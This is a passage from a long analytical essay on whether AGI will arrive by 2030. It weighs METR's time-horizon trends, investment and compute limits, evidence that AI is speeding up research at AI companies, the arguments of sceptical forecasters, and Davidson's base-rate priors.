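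Progress from reinforcement learning has been fast but not explosive. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that companies had scaled it up a great deal without very large jumps in ability. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the trend in AI's software skills, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. By November, METR's measurements had not shown this slowdown.

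The third driver was letting models think for longer before they answer. o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it spent up to 100 times longer thinking. The fourth was agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, a memory and a way to keep working towards a goal. The third and fourth drivers are now hard to separate, because an agent on a long task thinks, acts, looks at the result and thinks again. GPT-6 Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved, which shows how much the combination can matter. Todd called agents the most uncertain of his four drivers. A year later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

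### Why investment makes 2030 a turning point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had projected that training a model of the size Todd expected by 2028 would cost about $10 billion, which large technology companies can afford. Todd estimated that another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that would cost trillions. AI chips would be using at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many but would struggle to produce fifty times as many. AI companies would also run short of researchers to hire.

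AI companies may run short of money later than Todd first thought. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time he wrote. Higher revenue pays for more training, but power stations and chip factories still take a long time to build.

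A simple model shows how these limits affect a forecast. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between the effective computing power of 2025 and ten billion times as much, a range of ten tenfold increases, and is equally likely to arrive during any of them. Twelvefold annual growth covers 5.4 of these increases in five years, which gives a 54% chance of AGI by 2030. If growth then drops to 50% a year, each later year adds less than two percentage points.

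But the 54% depends on the range, and would be 27% if the range covered twenty factors of ten instead of ten. The investment limit is a good reason to think AGI less likely in any given year of the 2030s if it hasn't arrived by then, but it isn't evidence that the necessary amount of computing power is small. For that, Todd relied on trends in what models can do, especially METR's.

### METR's time horizons

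METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

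Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. On METR's curve, halving a task's length therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by about 1.5.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would need less time. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in 12 hours.

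METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

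Those figures are consistent with each other. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026 takes about four and a half doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months. Progress was also faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

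The individual values are uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR warned that its old tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and has since added longer ones.

The doubling time is more trustworthy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

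Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Models could therefore cross that range with little real improvement, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress in earlier years, but it can't explain the growth since o3, because o3 was already past that range.

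### What an extrapolation would have to mean

Suppose the best model's 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026. In the 44 months from then to December 2029, it would double 11 times if it doubled every four months, but only 6.3 times if it doubled every seven.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon, December 2029 | In working time | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 6,100 hours | Three years | Mid-2029 |
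| 7 months | About 230 hours | Six weeks | Autumn 2031 |

The projections depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting value. If the true starting value was an hour and a half, each line would reach any given level one doubling later, which is four months for the faster line and seven for the slower one. But the difference in doubling time puts the faster line 26 times as high as the slower one after less than four years.

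For the faster line to mean AGI, growth has to continue until the point where Todd expected money and electricity to run short, and the skill has to carry over from self-contained software tasks to the rest of cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. At a four-month doubling time, a skill whose horizon is a tenth as long is about 13 months behind, and one whose horizon is a thousandth as long is more than three years behind, which takes it well past 2030. Finally, a system that fails one long task in five has to be good enough, or become more reliable in the meantime.

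If progress follows the slower line, the case for AGI by 2030 needs a further assumption. A system that can manage six-week projects is not obviously AGI, because people in many jobs spend years building up knowledge and relationships. Perhaps most jobs could be divided into six-week pieces, or such a system would speed up AI research enough to steepen the line.

Forecasters disagree about how long a horizon is enough, even for coding. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, a year before the four-month trend reaches a horizon of one working year, so he must also have expected the doublings to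 speed up. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought extrapolating horizons was a weak enough method that they looked for others, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

There is direct evidence that performance on real work lags behind benchmark performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research task their models complete 80% of the time. METR-style horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing by 33 reduces the faster line's 6,100 hours to about 185 and the slower line's 230 hours to seven. A constant gap of that size equals five doublings, which would delay the faster line by 20 months and the slower one by almost three years. Naam thinks the gap is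 growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd had anticipated this gap. He thought the best case against AGI by 2030 was that AI would become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at vague ones that depend on a lot of context. His main reply was METR's trend, but that reply is weaker now that METR itself has found the gap.

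### How AI could speed up its own development

The second argument for AGI by 2030 requires only that AI become very good at AI research, not that the trend carry over to every kind of work.

1. AI models take over part of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. The company finds better algorithms and training methods sooner.
3. Those methods produce better models, which take over more of the research and do it better.
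4. The cycle repeats, and each round is quicker than the last if the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

For step 4, suppose that AI does all the research, that a company's supply of chips is fixed, and that doubling software efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress speeds up until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress gradually slows. A fairly small difference in *r* therefore decides whether the feedback can sustain itself.

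MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose essay Fodor was answering, cited estimates suggesting that *r* is above 1. Fodor pointed out that these came from four narrow fields: computer vision, sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, and programs for two kinds of mathematical problem. The computer vision data covered only ten years and the reinforcement learning data only four. The paper that presented the estimates also warned of serious problems with the methods.

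Fodor also rejected their claim that AI's research effort was growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They counted gains from extra computing power and better software for AI but not for people, although human researchers get better computers every year too. The sources of AI's growth also depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, companies would probably invest less in chips.

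One of the pair replied that it wasn't obvious why returns should diminish faster in a broad field than in a narrow one. There may be a limited number of ways to improve a draughts program, but many more ways to improve AI in general. But he put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at only about 40%, and said that the essay had not argued for AGI by 2030. Fodor seems right that these estimates are too weak to support confidence in explosive progress, though they don't rule it out either. In 2026 researchers began to measure the effect directly.

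### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

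METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

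The figure depends on how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspected a large one-off jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This matters for the feedback argument because a one-off jump doesn't imply that more will follow.

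Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There is some reason to think Anthropic wasn't exaggerating for publicity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

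Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. This is useful, but 11 weeks at one company is not a long time to find a bottleneck that hasn't started to slow progress.

### Other evidence from inside the companies

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is a large increase in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

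It's also unclear how much a 26% share speeds up research. If Claude did that part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, researchers would get about 1.35 times as much done. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from Anthropic's code output that its researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though he noted that colleagues disagreed. If work other than coding took half of researchers' time and was a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only double useful code output. A much bigger increase would suggest that the bottleneck was not strict. But a commenter on his post described a team that could test more product ideas than before and still found good ones about as often. Such a team writes far more code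 without making much more progress.

OpenAI's loss record avoids this problem because it measures the models rather than the researchers' activity. However, it doesn't show what caused the sevenfold acceleration. One would expect such an acceleration if AI were finding better ways to train AI, but a few good human ideas or a large increase in computing power could also have contributed. OpenAI wrote only that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

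### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's assessment and reason that if progress is running at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times normal. They estimate that this puts the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

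They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. One involves "research taste", which is skill at choosing which experiments to run, and another uses the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
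| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming self-sustaining feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

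The methods are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several draw on data from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one row. The forecasters acknowledge that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model assumes that feedback can sustain itself, which Fodor disputes. The February date also moves later when the group requires the model to match a lower speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

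The size of the surprise is another reason for caution. In August, Kokotajlo made the group's most aggressive forecast, and even he gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real speed-up were lower. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their estimate to 25% after seeing the report. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, they should raise it to about 63%.

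The forecasters reasonably reply that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong. They examine several explanations for its failure without settling on one. But until they know why it failed, it's hard to be confident in a corrected version.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and wrote an explainer about them, but he changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that forecasters have inferred too much from the METR report in two ways.

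More basically, he argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, not the further step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that this further step will be quick, because AI companies would need data from fields outside AI, which takes time to collect. METR's findings at Anthropic should not change their minds, since they don't cover that step.

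This seems correct, and the failures on METR's judgement tasks make it more convincing. The best reply is that some AI research is vaguely specified too. A system that chose research directions better than the best people would already have overcome much of the problem with vague tasks, and a company could set it to work on the rest. That makes the further step more likely, but some data will still take months or years to gather, however clever the researcher is.

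Tadepalli also argues that extra computing power for experiments may have contributed to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but did not rule out growth in experimental compute. He thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased that too, because researchers who get more done with AI can make good use of more experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

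He also doubts the large productivity gains that researchers report. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from this that AI makes their labour only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, although he expects the true effect to be somewhat higher.

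The survey probably understates AI's contribution, since it compares the latest models with GPT-5.2 and not with having no AI. Even so, multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.39, which is too little to explain METR's central estimate of 1.9 but almost exactly the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers. If the 1.9 is right, AI must still account for a speed-up of about 1.5 after allowing for the extra experiments, whereas the 1.4 requires very little from AI beyond what OpenAI's researchers reported.

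Tadepalli sees Google's recovery as further evidence of this. Many people, including him, had thought Google wouldn't catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic would use their better internal models to stay ahead. Google's public models have since nearly caught up with theirs, though he concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

All this is an argument against superintelligence in 2027, but it leaves plenty of room for AGI by the end of 2030. Suppose someone accepts Tadepalli's doubts and gives a 40% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that the further step to AGI then takes two years or less. That path alone gives a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A much more sceptical person might put the first figure at 10%. To get the overall chance down to 0.1%, that person would have to put the second figure at 1% and rule out every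 other path.

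## The case for a later date without near-certainty

Many people who follow AI closely hold a view between Bouchard's one in a thousand and the AI Futures Project's roughly even chance before 2028. They think AGI by 2030 is less likely than not, often for some of Bouchard's reasons, but they don't treat the chance as negligible. Some of the best-known people who argued this in 2025 have since moved to earlier dates, and one no longer holds this view.

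### Erdil on revenue and computing power

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, is the most quantitative case for a later date. Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance of it within ten. If that 30% were spread evenly over the decade, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 18%. His own estimate for 2030 would probably have been lower, because even the fastest trend he considered didn't reach full automation by then.

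Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and he distrusted forecasts based on how impressive models seem. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies building AI, so its revenue roughly tracks world spending on AI. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and assumed that AI would have automated this work by the time Nvidia's annual revenue reached that amount. At a constant growth rate, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

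Erdil expected the AI industry's growth rate to fall by about 30% each time its revenue doubled. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. He wrote that the exact size of the slowdown mattered for the date, but that any slowdown at all would still put full automation decades away.

That conclusion seems to depend on the figure more than he acknowledged. Going from $100 billion, roughly what buyers spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, to $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% per doubling, reaching $20 trillion takes about 34 years. With a 20% slowdown it takes 18 years, and with a 10% slowdown it takes 11.

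There are two other problems. A system could meet a capability definition of AGI long before customers had spent $20 trillion on it. And the slowdown hasn't appeared in the revenue of the leading AI companies, which by Todd's calculation has grown faster each year since 2024.

Erdil also argued that replacing remote workers would take far more computing power than people assume. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks evolution has made easy for people are hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. If that advantage keeps shrinking, AI may need as much computing power as the brains it replaces. By Erdil's estimate of what a brain does, all of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million people.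 He expected the world to have enough to match everyone in about 20 years. He admitted that nobody knows whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than a brain, so assuming the two are equal is only a reasonable default.

AGI by 2030 would therefore require something to break these trends. The obvious candidate is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold speed-up of this kind within the next decade. He thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote jobs, so AI wouldn't automate it much sooner. He also thought progress needs data and computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and that many of the best software improvements work only at large scale.

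Erdil has since become less sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, about five years earlier than before. He gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's view about 2030 has changed more than the shift in his median suggests. His old estimate of 10%, spread evenly over a decade, came to about 3% in any three years, so his near-term estimate has risen at least threefold, though the two definitions are similar rather than identical.

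### Patel and Karpathy on learning at work

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts that podcast, got his doubts from using the models. He had spent over a hundred hours getting them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't get better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then replacing them with a new student who gets written notes on what went wrong.

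Patel gave dates at which he would take an even bet. He said 2028 for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. The second was the ability he thought AI most lacked, and a median of 2032 leaves a substantial chance that it arrives by 2030. Patel acknowledged this, calling superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome".

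Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could work much like the way people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree, and AI was improving at both. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning from little experience.

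*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, points out a difficulty with this. When training rewards only success or failure, each attempt yields roughly one bit of information. That is tolerable for tasks that take minutes, but very slow for projects that take a month. The author thought current models lacked something, perhaps memory, judgement or continuous learning, but didn't know what. The author also doubted that models really learn from their context window, because if they did, they should have been able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. That evidence no longer holds, since models solved most of the puzzles in 2026.

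Andrej Karpathy took a similar view to Patel's. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still a decade away, and that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. One day earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Willison noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agents". Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, and agents fell short of that standard, partly because they couldn't keep learning.

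If "a decade away" is a median and the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the forecast implies about a 30% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who thought AGI was less likely to arrive in the early years than in the later ones might say 10 or 15%.

Karpathy's opinion of agents changed quickly after he said they needed ten years of work. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that within two months he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026, five months after his ten-year estimate, he was relying on agents for most of his own work and writing almost no code by hand. In May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team. None of this gives a new date for AGI, and because agents are strongest in software, his experience doesn't settle whether they can learn other jobs.

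### Patel's reversal

Patel became more sceptical, then less so. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, in "the next decade or two". He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He argued that if models would soon learn skills by themselves, it made little sense for AI companies to be paying for special training in tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.

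Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of these small tasks, so nobody can build a training programme for each. He also doubted the standard reply that automated AI researchers would solve the learning problem, calling it "super implausible" that researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI.

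Eleven months later, Patel had adopted the standard reply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His opinion of current models has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says they lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". He no longer thinks these shortcomings will prevent AI from automating AI research.

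The main reason is progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics point out that models prove things well but rarely invent new theories. Patel thinks this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proofs alone have limited value to them, while an AI company mostly wants whatever makes training work better, even if nobody understands why. He also thinks many advances in AI come from persistently combining existing ideas. One researcher told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

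One critic objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of pre-training between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it and generated artificial text, which they can do without experts from other fields.

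This partly answers Tadepalli's worry that the step from AI research to everything else needs data from outside AI. But filtering text from the internet doesn't create a record of what an editor learns in six months with one client. Patel is betting that automated researchers will find a method that makes such records unnecessary. They might, but his evidence is mostly about how good AI is at solving well-defined problems. Erdil, who has seen much of the same evidence, puts the chance of self-sustaining progress in the next three years at no more than 20%.

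### What doubt about current methods allows

The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the view he doubts into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Williams is broadly sympathetic to people who doubt the speed and scale of these changes, among whom he counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of change and that none of them is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right.

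Unlike Bouchard, someone who holds the middle position can believe that current methods will probably fail and still give them a 10 or 20% chance of succeeding. In the AAAI survey, for example, 76% of researchers called success from scaling current approaches unlikely or very unlikely. One reader replied to Bouchard that most of the field could still believe the chance is 10% or more. "Very unlikely" was a separate option, so people who chose "unlikely" may well have had a substantial probability in mind.

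Another reader correctly replied that leaving room for such a belief doesn't show that most researchers hold it. Mathers added that people attach very different percentages to these words. So the survey results are consistent with a 10% chance but can't establish it.

The starting probability also affects how far new evidence should move a forecast. Suppose METR's report on Anthropic was four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. A forecaster who started at 20% should then move to 50%, while one who started at 0.1% should move only to 0.4%.

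### Do the sceptical arguments fail together?

A sceptic could still try to reach a very low probability by combining several arguments. Suppose there are five, each of which would rule out AGI by 2030 if it were correct, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. AGI can then arrive by 2030 only if all five are mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

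If one shared error could undo all five, the chance that they all fail is 20%. Even a small risk of a shared error matters more than everything else in the calculation. A 1% chance of one is enough to keep the total above 1%, which is more than thirty times the independent figure. (These are upper limits, since AGI might not arrive even if every argument against it were wrong.)

The sceptics' arguments look much more like the second case. Sceptics say that models can't learn on the job, that they need too much data, that a new paradigm would take decades to mature, and that revenue trends point past 2030. Successfully automating AI research could invalidate all four arguments by producing better ways to learn, shortening the time from idea to working system, and making revenue grow faster. Kokotajlo expects this, and thinks problems such as data inefficiency will "melt away relatively quickly".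 Patel's forecast moved from a decade or two away to 2030 when he changed his mind about automated research, even though he kept most of his complaints about the models.

Erdil's 2025 figures also imply a good deal of overlap. He called his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong". He gave the singularity about a 10% chance overall, and about 50% if the arguments all failed. If any one of them would have been enough to prevent it, he must have put the chance that they would all fail at about 20%.

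Some of the arguments have a separate basis. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and some data would still take months to collect. It may be fairest to treat the sceptical case as two roughly independent arguments, one that AI won't automate AI research in time and another that shortages of chips and data would hold progress back even if it did. If each has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 9% chance that both are wrong. The 30% is only a guess, but lowering the combined chance to anywhere near 0.1% would require much more confidence than most of these sceptics express.

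### Where the three positions part

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreements into those about what current methods can achieve, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how quickly it improves once it contributes to its own development. They also suggest that people who expect a later date should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Neither seems to have happened yet. The best models can complete projects of about one week, and Anthropic put Claude's share of its research at 26% in August.

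Evidence could help settle these questions:

1. Can a model spend months in one job and improve as much as a good new employee would?
2. How well do skills carry over from tasks that software can grade to messy ones? Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts this among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The experiments he describes include a real café and a shop with AI managers.
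3. Once AI does most of a company's AI research, does progress keep speeding up, or do shortages of chips and data hold it back?
4. If current methods fall short, how long would a new one take to get from its first paper to AGI?
5. Do firms adopt AI slowly because it isn't good enough, or because of habit, regulation and cost?
6. How often have technologies this ambitious arrived within a few decades of serious work on them, and how accurate have earlier forecasts about AI been?

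## What base rates imply

People have worked on AI for 70 years without building AGI. That record is some reason to doubt that they will build it in the next four years, and a base rate can show how strong a reason it is. The most detailed attempt to calculate one is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the full version of his 2021 study. Davidson asks what probability of AGI by a given date would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how many AI researchers there were, how much computing power they used and whether anyone had built AGI.

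### Counting years as trials

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance.

The method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives certainty after a single sunrise, and it gives AGI a chance of zero until the first success. To avoid these extremes, Laplace added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but allows any number of imaginary failures.

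1. Before research starts, there is one imaginary success in *a* imaginary trials. The chance that the first year succeeds, the first-trial probability, is 1/*a*.
2. After *n* years of failure, there is still one success, now in *a* + *n* trials. The next year's chance is 1/(*a* + *n*).
3. The next year therefore fails with probability (*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n*). If it does, the year after fails with probability (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *n* + 1), and so on.
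4. Multiplying these gives the chance that all of the next *m* years fail. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n* + *m* − 1).
5. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, *m*/(*a* + *n* + *m* − 1).

For 2027 to 2030, *n* is 70 and *m* is 4. If *a* is 300, the yearly chances of failure are 369/370, 370/371, 371/372 and 372/373, which multiply to 369/373. The chance of AGI by 2030 is therefore 4/373, or about 1.1%. It rises to 4/173, or 2.3%, if *a* is 100, and to 4/75, or 5.3%, with Laplace's own value of 2.

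Laplace's value gives far too high a chance of success for a hard research project. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance within ten years would have been 99%. Davidson avoids both problems by choosing *a* to fit a judgement about a longer period. If the chance of AGI in the first 20 years is judged to be 10%, *a* has to be 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials, but both give a 1.6% chance for 2027 to 2030.

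Seventy years without AGI also limit how high the estimate can go. However easy AGI looked in 1956, this formula can't give more than a 4/74, or 5.4%, chance of AGI in the next four years. People with short timelines therefore need strong evidence beyond the base rate.

### Which past cases to use

Everything else depends on *a*, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with four reference classes. The last column below shows the formula's results for 2027 to 2030 using his values.

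| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight he gave it | AGI in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most | At least 0.1%; 1.1%; 3.3% |
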